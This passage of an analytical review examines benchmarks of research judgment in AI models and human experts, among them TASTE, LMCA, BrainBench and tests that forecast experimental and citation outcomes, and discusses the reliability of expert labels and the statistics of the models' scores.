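Averaging did not work as well as discussion either. When Baig and colleagues averaged each strongly confident researcher's first score with their partner's, agreement with the other pair was 57%, compared with 68% after the partners had talked. These figures come from only 44 and 58 comparisons respectively, so the difference could be due to chance. The evidence is better for proposals that answer different questions. For strongly confident preferences with a gap of at least two points, agreement was 59% before discussion and 79% after it. But many of these comparisons involve the same few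 proposals, so they provide less evidence than their number suggests.

One researcher also supplied 30 of the 58 comparisons used to calculate the 68%. That researcher's agreement with others rose only slightly, from 59% across all first-round preferences to 62% on strong ones. For the other 28 comparisons, which came from the six other researchers who expressed strong preferences, agreement was about 75%.

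Most of the judgments that Baig and colleagues collected would fail Dalkey's test, because four-fifths of the preferences after discussion matched those of the other pair no more often than chance. This comparison is harsh, since Dalkey had the pooled answers of whole groups in mind and these are the preferences of individuals. Still, the results suggest that careful experts can identify a minority of comparisons on which others will agree with them, which is a narrower claim than that careful experts agree.

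### Where the 77% comes from

The final estimate of human performance is 77%. For two proposals that answer the same question, the calculation is simple because the researchers in the other pair scored both. For proposals that answer different questions, often no researcher outside the anchor's pairs scored both, so Baig and colleagues combined scores from different people. If the anchor preferred proposal A to proposal B, they picked a score for A at random from the two researchers who had rated it in the other pair, did the same for B, and checked whether A's score was higher. They dropped ties, which left 85 of the 92 proposal pairs.

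This method probably understates agreement a little, because a 3 from one researcher may mean the same as a 4 from another. When Baig and colleagues counted only pairs of proposals scored by the same outside researcher, agreement was 83%, but there were just 50 such pairs.

Other choices about which data to keep can lower the 77% figure for human agreement. To apply the cap of ten appearances, Baig and colleagues had to decide which pairs to delete. When they made most of these deletions at random, human agreement ranged from 70% to 82%. Four proposals still appear ten times each, and removing them shrinks the benchmark to 52 pairs and lowers human agreement to about 70%. Baig and colleagues also left out ratings for another 24 questions, which only four of the researchers had judged and for which the proposals were generated differently. They considered these data worse because agreement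 was much lower. That decision makes sense if agreement is the sign of good data, but it also means that the 77% describes the material on which the researchers agreed most.

For a choice between two options, 77% agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.54, compared with 0.35 for the 2021 NeurIPS committees. However, those committees had to decide on every submission, whereas TASTE keeps only pairs that one expert found clearly unequal. An AI that matched the experts on TASTE would therefore not have been tested on the close comparisons that a funder with a shortlist faces.

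### How much of the disagreement was error

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and identified 129 disagreements in the transcripts.

| Main cause of the disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique will generalise | 23% |
| Different weights for importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher had misread the proposal | 17% |
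| One researcher did not know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far a proposal had to answer the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

Better reading, writing and information could remove the 37% of disagreements that come from misreadings, confusing text, unclear instructions and gaps in knowledge. Experiments might eventually settle some of the disagreements about facts, but usually not before somebody has to choose a proposal.

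Researchers can discuss a proposal and still disagree about how much weight to give its strengths and weaknesses. For example, two researchers considered a proposal to check whether jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's safeguards, leave detectable traces in the model's behaviour. One ranked it first because it was a simple step that later work could build on. The other ranked it below a competing proposal because it lacked novelty. They kept their rankings after hearing each other out, and it is hard to say which of them made a mistake.

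The shares are approximate because they depend on a single AI model, Fable 5, which summarised the transcripts, derived the categories and assigned each disagreement to one of them. If they are roughly right, about a third of the expert disagreements are removable error, and the share exceeds half only if disagreements about facts also count. To reduce factual disagreements, Baig and colleagues recommend that future studies ask researchers to rate proposals only within their narrower specialisms.

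### How the models scored

Baig and colleagues tested 19 models released between October 2025 and July 2026. They gave each model two proposals and the instructions the human raters had received, and had it predict which proposal a particular researcher had scored higher. To reduce the influence of presentation, they averaged each model's answers over both orders of the proposals, and over versions with and without the questions the proposals were answering.

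The scores ranged from 41% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 60% for Anthropic's Fable 5, and averaged 52%. Each score has a margin of error of about ten points. If 19 models had guessed independently on 92 pairs, the best could be expected to score about 60% too, so Fable 5's first place alone is weak evidence of skill.

Fable 5's results give some further evidence for this standard. When the model compared proposals, its score rose from 48% at the lowest reasoning effort to 60% at the highest. When it scored them one at a time, its score rose from 46% to 58%. No other model improved in both settings. We would not expect lucky guesses to improve in this way, although both results come from the same 92 pairs.

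The ranking of the models depends on how they are prompted. When Baig and colleagues asked models for their own preferences instead of a prediction about a researcher, Opus 5 rose from 51% to 62%, while Fable 5 stayed at 60%. Kimi K3 reached 66% when it could also see examples of the researchers' earlier ratings. Such examples lowered some other models' scores, and models that saw them often relied on crude rules about which techniques a given researcher liked. A model can score higher this way without judging research better. Nobody appears to have published TASTE scores for models released after July 2026.

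Two weaknesses help to explain the low scores. First, many models were sensitive to the order in which they saw the proposals. Swapping the order changed the most sensitive model's probabilities by 25 percentage points on average, and Fable 5's by four. The more sensitive models tended to score lower, even though the scoring averages over both orders.

Secondly, models paid too much attention to the question. Baig and colleagues had told raters to judge each proposal on its merits and not on how well it answered the question, because they considered all the answers adequate. The models had the same instructions. Yet when two proposals answered the same question, the models based 42% of their justifications mainly on how well each proposal answered it, compared with 5% when the questions differed. The effect on Fable 5 was large:

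| | Different questions (74 pairs) | Same question (18 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers in the other pair | 76% | 82% |
| Fable 5 with the questions shown | 69% | 31% |
| Fable 5 with the questions hidden | 61% | 47% |

Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models by an average of 17 points on the 18 pairs. Baig and colleagues cite Fable 5's 69% on the other 74 pairs as a reason to think future models could close the gap. On those pairs, Fable 5 was only seven points behind the researchers, which is within the margin of error. But the 69% is the better of its two results, and it scored 61% with the questions hidden.

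A further analysis suggests that models and researchers also had different priorities. Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal in each pair was more important, which was more tractable and which was more novel. The models' judgments of importance correlated strongly with their own overall preferences (0.56 to 0.83) but weakly with the researchers' labels (0.07 to 0.23). Their judgments of novelty correlated moderately with the labels (0.36 to 0.51) and hardly at all with their own preferences. The models could often tell which proposal was more novel but gave this less weight than the researchers did. Since the researchers themselves disagreed about how to weigh the same criteria, part of the gap between 60% and 77% may reflect different values rather than a lack of skill.

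### Whether the comparison was fair

When Baig and colleagues presented TASTE on LessWrong, an online forum, a reader objected to the conclusion that models do worse than human researchers. The researchers had discussed and revised their judgments, but the models had not. And before the discussions, the researchers had agreed with one another hardly more often than chance.

Baig and colleagues confirmed both points. They replied that giving a model more time to reason is a better test than making it imitate a conversation, because a capable model should use the extra time more efficiently. But they accepted that it might be fairer to say that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. They had left this qualification out because the two people spent less than an hour each on a label. The reader urged them to change the conclusion anyway, since people were already citing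 such results in the debate over whether AI lacks taste, and asked whether a debate between several models might be all that is missing.

The reader is right about the wording. The reply about reasoning time holds for Fable 5, but the other models didn't improve consistently with more of it. A conversation can also give someone information they lack, which private reasoning cannot. Copies of one model would have little to tell each other, but models from different developers might have more. The missing human baseline is easier to supply. Baig and colleagues recorded every researcher's scores before discussion, so they could check how often the initial scores of the other pair of researchers match the final labels on the same 92 pairs. If they matched close to 60% of the time, the best model would be about as good as a researcher working alone.

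Another reader thought neither side could give a considered opinion. The researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, while Fable 5 used few tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) and could not search the web. Experts who follow the IDEA protocol remotely typically get two weeks for at most 20 to 30 questions. More time doesn't always help. Dalkey's students were most accurate with about 30 seconds per question, though he warned against applying this to more complex judgments. Ten minutes is a real weakness for a standard that depends on considered judgment. With more time, the researchers might have agreed more often or found more to disagree about.

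### Whose agreement the labels record

All ten researchers came from MATS, a fellowship programme in AI safety, or Constellation, a research centre. Baig and colleagues acknowledge that these researchers' views may not represent the wider field, and that they sometimes rated proposals outside their own area, though the confidence filter should reduce the effect. Hemming and colleagues advise recruiting 10 to 20 people who are as diverse as possible, because seniority and reputation are poor guides to who will judge well. TASTE just meets the minimum, but it does not pool its experts' answers as IDEA does. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels, three supplied 79 between them, and four supplied none. A model that learned the preferences of three people could therefore do very well on the benchmark, although all ten researchers helped to check the labels, so it reflects more than one person's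 taste.

The instructions may also have produced some of the agreement. Raters were told to imagine themselves as mentors in Anthropic's programme and to focus on questions where they could form preferences that an experienced researcher in the area would share. A rater who follows these instructions is partly predicting what colleagues think. Comparing the labels with the judgments of others in the same community will not reveal this.

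The proposals also all come from a single model. Baig and colleagues chose this because they want to know whether AI can sort high-quality AI output, which an automated safety programme would need. But this leaves open whether a good score would carry over to proposals written by people. Zhong and colleagues ran a blinded expert review outside AI safety, in which AI-written proposals trailed human papers least in presentation and most in their expected chance of success. If the same is true of safety research, a set of polished AI proposals may contain few of the ideas that experts value most.

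Baig and colleagues paraphrased human proposals and asked researchers to choose between these and AI-written ones, without a discussion stage or confidence ratings. Each kind won about half the time, but the researchers agreed with one another only about half the time, so Baig and colleagues put the result down mostly to noise. In December 2025 they had also entered two AI-written proposals, produced with a different set-up, in a real selection round for Anthropic's fellowship without telling the selectors. One came last and the other came 37th out of 74, and nobody noticed that an AI had written them. Baig and colleagues see this partly as a sign that models can write good proposals and partly as a limitation of reviewers who are short of time.

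## The case for rating arguments instead of conclusions

TASTE asks experts for a verdict on a whole proposal, so their different priorities affect every label. Cooper and colleagues ask for a narrower judgment of how good a particular argument against a position is. They think people who disagree about a conclusion can often agree about the quality of an argument for or against it.

One of their examples is utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one that produces the most good overall. Suppose Alice defends it. Bob could reply that our moral intuitions about some cases depend on more than the consequences, or that the theory breaks down if amounts of good can be infinite. Supporters and opponents can agree that both objections are sensible, that the first is more central and that the second is harder to dispute. They can also agree that the second is nearly irrelevant if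 Alice limited her claim to finite cases. An argument is therefore easier to rate when the rater knows exactly what the other side has said.

Cooper and colleagues admit that rating arguments instead of conclusions is hard to justify theoretically. But they point out that philosophers have settled few of their big debates, yet both sides often agree on which arguments are important, and textbooks mostly teach arguments.

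### An argument about Aunt Dahlia

Many philosophers hold that purely factual premises (an "is") cannot establish a moral conclusion (an "ought"). One text that Cooper and colleagues had experts consider tries to show otherwise:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

According to one critique, the argument fails because its first premise already contains an "ought". This is wrong, because the premise only reports what someone believes, and a person who rejects morality altogether could accept it. Three experts gave this critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. According to another critique, the hidden "ought" is in the second premise, because Aunt Dahlia's beliefs include moral ones. The same experts gave this second critique 0.95, 1 and 1.

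Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, gave the mistaken critique a score of 0.9. Its explanation was that the first premise improperly introduces a moral claim through the content of the belief. Cooper and colleagues describe this as a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches the wrong verdict without much reasoning. Showing models some rated examples first made them reason more thoroughly and prevented some of these errors.

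The example suits the view well because an expert can tell by logic alone that the first critique fails, without knowing whether facts can ever imply duties. But many other critiques depend on judgments that logic cannot settle.

### What the experts rate

The Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA) dataset consists of position texts, critiques of them and expert ratings of the critiques. The paper, whose text dates from September 2025, describes a version with 951 critiques of 442 positions and 1,458 ratings. The version that Cooper and colleagues released in August 2026 has 1,461 critiques of 560 positions and 2,140 ratings. The tests of agreement described below used the earlier version.

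The positions come mainly from books, magazines, blogs and forums, and cover ethics, philosophy of mind, decision theory, politics and AI safety. *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available*, which announced an early release, reported that only a small minority of the material at the time concerned AI safety or decision theory, though the team planned to add more. Models wrote about half the critiques in the 2025 version. To find difficult cases, the team had models write many critiques and kept some on which the best AI judges disagreed.

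Experts score each critique from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions:

| Dimension | What the expert assesses |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How much the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims |
| Correctness | How much of the critique is true |
| Clarity | Whether a careful reader can pin down its meaning |
| Dead weight | How much of it adds nothing to the argument |
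| Single issue | Whether it sticks to one objection |
| Overall | How good it is, starting from strength × centrality |

Centrality has a numerical meaning. Suppose an author gives two independent reasons for a conclusion. Each has a 50% chance of being true, and either would be enough, so the conclusion is 75% likely. Refuting one reason would lower this by a third, to 50%, so an attack on that reason has a centrality of about 0.33.

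Strength and centrality are hard to separate. Suppose a critic shows that approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like, fails an unimportant test that the critic considers vital. If the critic's target is the claim that approval voting passes every vital test, the critique is central but weak, with scores of perhaps 1.0 for centrality and 0.2 for strength. If the target is only the claim that approval voting passes this particular test, the critique is peripheral but strong, with 0.2 for centrality and 1.0 for strength. The product, which represents the share of the position that the critique refutes, is 0.2 in both cases. Two experts could therefore differ widely on both scores and still agree on how much of the position is refuted, so Cooper and colleagues compare only the products.

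The rating instructions also settle some questions on which careful people might differ. Appeals to authority don't count toward a critique's strength. If a position is ambiguous, experts mostly use the plausible reading under which the critique is weakest. They must not mark a critique down because they had already thought of it. These rules make scores easier to compare, but some of the agreement between experts comes from following the same rules rather than from independently reaching the same judgment.

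### Scoring a model against the experts

One of the two measures in the paper, the weighted pairwise ranking loss, tests whether a model puts critiques of the same position in the right order. A loss is an error score, so lower is better. Here is an example with invented scores:

| Critique | Expert's overall score | Model's overall score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.3 |

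The model scores both A and B above C, as the expert does, so those two comparisons add no penalty. But it also scores B above A, and the penalty for that error is the gap between the expert's scores, 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. The loss for this position is the average over the three comparisons, 0.4 / 3, or about 0.13. If the model had scored A and B equally, the penalty would have been half as large. Weighting by the expert's gap makes sense because reversing two critiques that the expert scored 0.45 and 0.43 may not be a mistake.

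Guessing would give an average loss of 0.27 in this example, but the figure depends on how widely the expert's scores are spread. On the 2025 dataset, random ratings had a loss of 0.173, and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-5, had 0.080.

A model can get the order right while scoring everything too generously. The second measure therefore compares the scores themselves, where each Δ is the absolute difference between the model's score and the expert's:

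loss = 0.5 × Δ overall + 0.2 × Δ (strength × centrality) + 0.1 × Δ clarity + 0.1 × Δ correctness + 0.05 × Δ dead weight + 0.05 × Δ single issue

If the expert rates a critique's clarity below 0.5, only the clarity and overall scores count, with equal weight, because the other scores mean little when the critic's meaning is unclear. For the mistaken critique about Aunt Dahlia, Opus 4 differed from the main rater, Emery Cooper, by 0.9 overall, 0.9 on the product and 1.0 on correctness, so its loss was 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.10 = 0.73. The expert who gave the critique 0.05 had a loss of 0.045.

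### How closely the experts agreed

Emery Cooper rated nearly every critique, and three colleagues each rated more than a hundred of the same ones. On the second measure, all three were closer to her first ratings than GPT-5 was:

| Second rater | Shared critiques | Colleague's loss | GPT-5's loss on the same critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Chi Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |
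| Alexander Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |

A more thorough test used 52 randomly chosen critiques of 19 positions. Four experts rated all of them, and two more rated the first 43 and the first 23. They then spent seven to eight hours in two meetings, plus some time in writing, discussing their ratings. They were to change a score only in response to an argument and not merely because others disagreed. Cooper and colleagues measured how far each expert was from the average of the final ratings:

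| | All 52 critiques | The critiques that all six experts rated |
|---|---|---|
| Experts before discussion | 0.081 to 0.127 | 0.064 to 0.149 |
| Experts after discussion | 0.058 to 0.069 | 0.044 to 0.065 |
| GPT-5 | 0.169 | 0.153 |

The comparison slightly favours the experts because their own scores are part of the average. With four raters, each rater's distance from the group average is three quarters of their distance from the average of the other three. Correcting for this would raise the highest final figure for any expert across all 52 critiques from 0.069 to about 0.09, still far below GPT-5's 0.169. The experts' advantage before discussion is less clear. On the critiques that everyone rated, the expert furthest from the final average was about as far off as GPT-5, although the margins of error are wide with so few critiques.

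Some of the improvement did not require discussion. Before seeing her colleagues' scores, Emery Cooper rechecked most of her own, and her distance from the final average fell from 0.123 to 0.077. She could consult AI judges' ratings while doing so, but these seemed to help much less than the rechecking. The improvement from rechecking suggests that many of the first scores contained slips.

The experts most often disagreed because they read a text differently or expected different amounts of detail from a successful critique. Discussion reduced nearly all the large disagreements to 0.3 or less, but three stayed larger. In one, the experts still found each other's interpretations implausible. Another concerned the claim that poverty does not make people less free, because only active interference by others can do that. The critic compares someone born without legs with someone whose government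 removed their legs at birth, and finds it odd to call only the second person unfree. The experts' overall scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.78, depending on how convincing they found the comparison. The third concerned a proposal to make every district match the country's ethnic proportions. The critic objects that people have a right to choose where they live. The scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.70, and the experts could not agree on how far anyone making the proposal would already have taken this right into account.

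The six experts discussed the critiques as one group, so their final agreement would be weak evidence by itself, like that of a single NIH panel. Their first ratings are better evidence because each expert gave them without seeing the others' ratings.

Experts largely agreed on the strength of one critique even though some accepted its conclusion and others rejected it. This is the most direct support for the claim about conclusions, but it is only one case. A fuller test would ask the experts how likely each position is to be true, then check whether those who disagree about the positions agree about the strength of the critiques.

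### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

Cooper and colleagues have since given LMCA a 60% weight in their Conceptual Reasoning Index. The other 40% is split equally between ACCoRD, which tests whether a model's stated beliefs and preferences are logically consistent, and DTBench, a test of decision theory.

Decision theory is the study of rational choice. The 407 multiple-choice questions in DTBench are about situations in which someone can reliably predict what a model will do, or in which the model deals with near-copies of itself. Experts disagree about what it is rational to do in some of these situations, but a question about what a particular theory recommends can still have a correct answer. Oesterheld wrote most of the questions, and Emery Cooper checked them all. Another 130 questions are about which approach a model favours, and the index excludes them. Anthropic's Fable 5 answers 98%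 of the 407 questions correctly, so DTBench can barely distinguish between the best models any more.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, explains that the index's LMCA score is the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings, multiplied by 100. The index uses neither of the losses from the 2025 paper. Cooper and colleagues estimate that the label ceiling is about 85. With scores of 100 on the other two tests, the ceiling for the index is therefore about 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91.

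As of 10 August 2026, Anthropic's Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6, with a margin of error of 2.1. Fable 5, which came first on TASTE, scored lower. The best scores had risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that models will begin to approach the LMCA ceiling in about August 2027. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues also used LMCA and DTBench to evaluate models they had trained to avoid risk, in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026).

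A ceiling of 85 implies that the expert ratings have a reliability of about 0.72 (0.85 squared), compared with roughly 0.3 for a single reviewer of papers or grants. Part of the difference is probably because quality varies more in LMCA, which contains many plainly bad critiques. The ceiling also doesn't account for mistakes that the experts share.

### One main rater and her colleagues

Emery Cooper rated all but 16 of the 1,461 critiques in the August 2026 release. A model that does well on LMCA has therefore largely learned to predict one person's judgments. Cooper and colleagues respond that in the cross-ratings, her colleagues' judgments are closer to hers than the best model's were in 2025.

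But the three people who did most of the cross-rating also worked on the dataset with her, and all four belong to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They routinely discuss large disagreements, which may have taught them to rate alike over time. Cooper and colleagues accept that other raters might have produced different results. They could test this by giving the rating instructions to philosophers outside the group, preferably ones who disagree with the group about the positions.

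Emery Cooper also rechecked the ratings where she differed most from the strongest AI judges. This takes little effort and can find mistakes, but not those she shares with the models. Each correction in a model's favour also brings the labels closer to the models the dataset is supposed to test. The team keeps the original ratings, so researchers can check how much difference the corrections make.

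### Style as a clue to quality

In LMCA, critiques written by models are disproportionately weak, while long critiques written by the researchers are almost always strong. Cooper and colleagues suspect that a model could score well just by noticing such patterns. The experts don't see who wrote a critique, but they can often guess, so style may also have influenced the labels.

Untrained models seem to be misled by style. In *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, the LMCA team tested the open model Qwen 3.6-27B on critiques that experts had rated 0.1 or lower. It rated 29% of the model-written critiques and 10% of the human-written ones at 0.9 or higher. Fluent, confident prose may have raised its ratings. However, the team had used AI judges to help select the model-written critiques, which made the dataset more likely to include critiques that such judges overrate.

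After the team trained Qwen on expert ratings, it no longer gave any of these weak critiques such a high score. It also became better at ranking critiques it had not seen before. This gain remained when the critiques were reworded, which suggests that the model had not merely learned to distrust a certain way of writing. Results for Mandarin translations were mixed. The trained model did worse than the untrained one in two of five runs, but in another run, longer training made it almost as accurate in Mandarin as in English.

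These results make it unlikely that the gains come only from memorised wording, but the team accepts that other superficial clues could survive a rewrite. For example, a reworded critique may have the same length and level of detail as the original. One way to measure the problem would be to test a simple program that is given only the length and origin of each critique.

### When the argument depends on the conclusion

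Sometimes an expert cannot rate a critique without taking a side. If a position rests entirely on the existence of God and the critic denies that God exists, scoring the critique's strength comes close to judging whether God exists. Thought experiments cause a similar problem, because people who accept a conclusion tend to find the examples that support it more intuitive. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge both problems. Their raters tried to consider what other people would find intuitive, and the team found that contested conclusions caused much less disagreement than differences of interpretation.

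The recommended remedy for problems of interpretation is to supply more context. In one position text, the author argues that selecting a deaf embryo during fertility treatment is morally similar to deafening a newborn baby. A critic appeals to person-affecting views, on which an act is wrong only if it makes some particular person worse off. The objection seems strong at first, but weaker to someone who knows the standard arguments against such views. Experts would disagree less if the text made clear which of those arguments to take into account, but whoever writes the text would then be making part of the judgment for the experts.

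Even with reliable ratings of arguments, somebody still has to combine the arguments into a conclusion. Cooper and colleagues think rating arguments helps with this, and observe that people typically reach philosophical conclusions by considering arguments. Experiments on debates between AI models have tested whether arguments help human judges, but those experiments used questions with known answers.

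This step can be large when the decision is about funding. Experts could agree that supplying the evidence in one batch is a central weakness of the scaffold proposal and still disagree about whether it deserves the money more than its rival. Under the rating instructions, an objection to an experiment keeps its full strength even if a minor change to the design would answer it, but a funder would want to know whether the team could make that change.

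## The case for letting later results decide

TASTE and LMCA both grade a model against expert opinion, so a model with better judgment than the experts would lose marks for correctly disagreeing with them. Some researchers would rather grade predictions against later results. When experts disagree about which of two ideas is better, someone can carry out both, and whoever predicts the winner more often across many such pairs has the better judgment. On this view, the number and seniority of the experts on each side don't matter.

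An early example is BrainBench, a set of 200 recent abstracts from the *Journal of Neuroscience*, introduced in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024). Each abstract came in two versions, the original and one in which neuroscientists had changed the result but kept the text coherent. The 171 human participants picked the original 63.4% of the time, or 66.2% when they felt most expert on the item. A language model's choice was the version whose text it predicted better, and the models averaged 81.4%. They did much worse when given only the sentences that differed between versions, so they seem to have used the background and methods too. But the models were far from independent judges, since item difficulty correlated at 0.75 between models, compared with 0.15 between models and people.

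Recognising the real result in a finished abstract is also easier than predicting a result. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) made this objection in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* and designed a harder test, in which the judge sees two ideas and no results.

### Predicting which idea will win

In one of their examples, the judge reads descriptions of two methods for jailbreaking a model and predicts which will succeed more often on a set of benchmarks.

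Wen and colleagues had a model extract ideas and results from papers at AI conferences. They paired ideas only within the same paper, because results from different papers may depend on different settings. They counted the idea that did better on most benchmarks as the winner, and dropped ties and pairs with fewer than three benchmarks. Sixteen students then checked the test pairs against the papers. In successive checks of 400 pairs, the share of wrong labels fell from 11% to 2.5%. The most common mistake was about which direction counts as better, so even a standard based on results needs people to decide what counts as winning. A high attack success rate, for example, is a good result in a paper about attacks but a bad one in a paper about defences.

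In each of the 1,585 pairs in the final test set, at least one idea appeared after 1 June 2024, when GPT-4.1's training data ends. Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 further (fine-tuned it) on 6,000 older pairs and gave it a search tool that summarised relevant papers from before that date. This system picked the winner 77% of the time. With the search tool but no fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 scored about 52%. Fine-tuning it to write out its reasoning before answering did not help, perhaps because the reasoning it learned from was its own and often unsound.

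To compare the system with human experts, Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers in language processing and gave them 45 pairs from five topics. Five researchers judged each pair, each spending about nine minutes on it. Their majority verdict was right 48.9% of the time, while the system was right 64.4% of the time.

### Twenty-nine pairs against twenty-two

These percentages correspond to 29 and 22 correct answers out of 45. The 16-percentage-point gap could be due to chance, since its standard error is about 10 points if the system and the experts made their mistakes independently. The 77% on the full test set is much stronger evidence that the system can predict something, but no experts judged those pairs. The 45 pairs were also difficult, and the system did worse on them than usual.

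Wen and colleagues also report a more generous human score of 60%, which counts only the best expert on each topic, but they chose those experts using the same 45 pairs. With about nine pairs per topic, the best of five people flipping coins would get almost 70% right on average, so the 60% is not evidence that any of the experts could do the task.

The experts also agreed less than it appears. On average, an expert's answer matched the majority of the five 75.1% of the time, which Wen and colleagues compare with agreement on conference decisions. But each expert's own vote counts towards the majority. Five coin-flippers would split 3–2 in 20 of the 32 possible outcomes, 4–1 in ten and 5–0 in two, so their average agreement with their own majority would be

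(20 × 3/5 + 10 × 4/5 + 2 × 5/5) / 32 = 0.69

The 75.1% figure implies that any two experts agreed between 55% and 63% of the time, for a kappa of roughly 0.10 to 0.25. That is only slightly better than the agreement among the safety researchers in TASTE before discussion.

Chance also means something different for the models. Wen and colleagues showed each pair to a model twice, in both orders, and marked it wrong unless it picked the winner both times. Under this rule, judges with no skill at all can get very different scores:

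| Judge without skill | Score when each pair appears once | Score when both orders must be right |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses afresh each time | 50% | 25% |
| Always picks the first idea | 50% | 0% |
| Guesses once and sticks to the same idea | 50% | 50% |

Wen and colleagues describe untrained models that score about 50% as no better than random guessing. That is too harsh unless the models were perfectly consistent, because inconsistent answers received no marks. If GPT-4.1 had received half a mark for each one, its score would have risen from 52% to somewhere between 52% and 76%, depending on how often its two answers disagreed. The scoring rule also makes the fine-tuned system's lead over the experts look smaller than it was, because the experts did not have to answer twice.

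### When authors referee their own contest

A paper usually compares its authors' own method with older ones, and the authors have reasons to tune their method more carefully and choose benchmarks that suit it. A judge who can tell which method is the authors' own could therefore predict many winners without understanding why either works.

Wen and colleagues described older methods using the papers that introduced them, since a later paper might describe a rival briefly or unfairly. They tested whether the system relied on shortcuts. It was about as accurate when the newer idea lost as when it won, so it was not simply favouring newer ideas. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas did not mislead it either. Wen and colleagues also had a model propose hundreds of other shortcuts, such as favouring mathematically complex ideas. The system's accuracy averaged 68.5% on pairs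 where a given shortcut favoured the wrong idea and 81.3% where it favoured the right one. The system may therefore rely on shortcuts to some extent, which Wen and colleagues say they cannot rule out.

These checks cannot correct a label that is wrong because the authors ran an unfair comparison. Unpublished experiments are better for this. Wen and colleagues had 33 pairs, each comparing a new idea with its baseline, from projects that other researchers ran for a separate study. The system got 21 right (63.6%), and random guessing would do at least this well about 8% of the time. The score would be more informative alongside the score from always choosing the baseline.

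In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan instead took 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards, used 869 of them for testing, and fine-tuned a model with only eight billion parameters. Counting a pair as correct only if the model was right in both orders, it scored 77.1%, while GPT-5, without fine-tuning, scored 61.1%. A leaderboard combines results from many papers, so a single team's choice of which methods to compare against matters less, though teams still submit their own results.

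The small model lost its lead on 705 later pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, where it scored 45.7% and GPT-5 scored 46.0%. Its earlier test pairs had come from the same leaderboards and years as its training pairs. Both scores are still well above the 25% expected from guessing afresh each time. A version that Mule and colleagues trained to explain its answers did slightly better, at 49.1%, but its explanations were often superficial remarks, such as that one idea was more recent, although the descriptions contained no dates.

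### Running the experiments afresh

Running new experiments is the cleanest way to avoid the biases of published comparisons. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had three AI models propose 288 changes to working programs for eight small machine-learning tasks, carry them out and measure the effect. They asked for half the changes to improve the score and for the other half to be plausible but make it worse. Five models with no special training in making such predictions then saw each change and predicted the new score.

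Anthropic's Opus 5.5 did best, correctly predicting the direction of the change for 82% of the ideas. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.70 with the measured changes. Kimi K3, an open model, came last with 69% and 0.36. All five models underestimated how much the larger changes would matter. More reasoning helped the three strongest models but not the other two.

Part of the models' success may come from guessing whether the proposer meant an idea to improve or harm the score, although the proposals were not supposed to reveal this. Ideas meant to improve the score did so 88% of the time when Fable 5.1 proposed them, 62% for GPT-6 Astra and 52% for Kimi K3. Most of the ideas meant to harm the score did harm it. Someone who knew only the intent behind each idea would have predicted the direction of its effect correctly about three-quarters of the time.

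Still, untrained models have become useful at this kind of forecast. If the effects of ideas follow a bell curve, always running the idea that Opus 5.5 ranks first would achieve about 70% of the gain from the best idea available. Bansal and colleagues tested no people, so their result can't show whether the model has better judgment than a researcher. They also ran each idea only once, and a good idea can do badly in a single run by chance. Even a perfect judge would therefore get some of these outcomes wrong, and nobody has measured how many.

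### Citations as the outcome

Most research never enters a contest that a benchmark can score, so researchers judge it by proxy outcomes, which are later, observable results that stand in for the work's true worth. Many of these outcomes measure how highly the work is regarded.

In *TastyBench*, Mahajan and colleagues ranked 38 papers by how quickly they gained citations in their first 15 months. The papers all proposed ways to improve the reasoning of language models through reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward. Mahajan and colleagues had models read summaries of two approaches at a time and recommend one, then combined each model's choices into a ranking. Leading models of late 2025 were about equally bad at matching the citation ranking, even when the instructions stated that only citation speed mattered. When Gemini 2.5 Pro read the full introduction and methods section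 of each paper, its ranking had a correlation of 0.525 with the citation ranking.

Mahajan and colleagues treat 0.525 as a rough lower bound for superhuman taste and conclude that current models do not have it. But they acknowledge that they have no human baseline, so nobody knows whether an expert could reach 0.525 or even 0.2. They also suspect that how quickly a paper gathers citations partly reflects its authors' prestige and access to computing power. The set contains only published papers with at least 20 citations, so it cannot show whether a model recognises an idea that will fail.

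A much larger study, *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026), had very different results. The researchers formed 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period, and trained models to pick the one with more citations. Their best model chose correctly in 82.7% of 1,000 test pairs, up from 69.7% before training. GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% without that training, and chance could easily explain the 1.1-point difference. The models were newer than those in TastyBench, and the comparisons were probably easier, because one paper in each pair had to have significantly more citations. TastyBench ranks moderately successful papers on one narrow topic.

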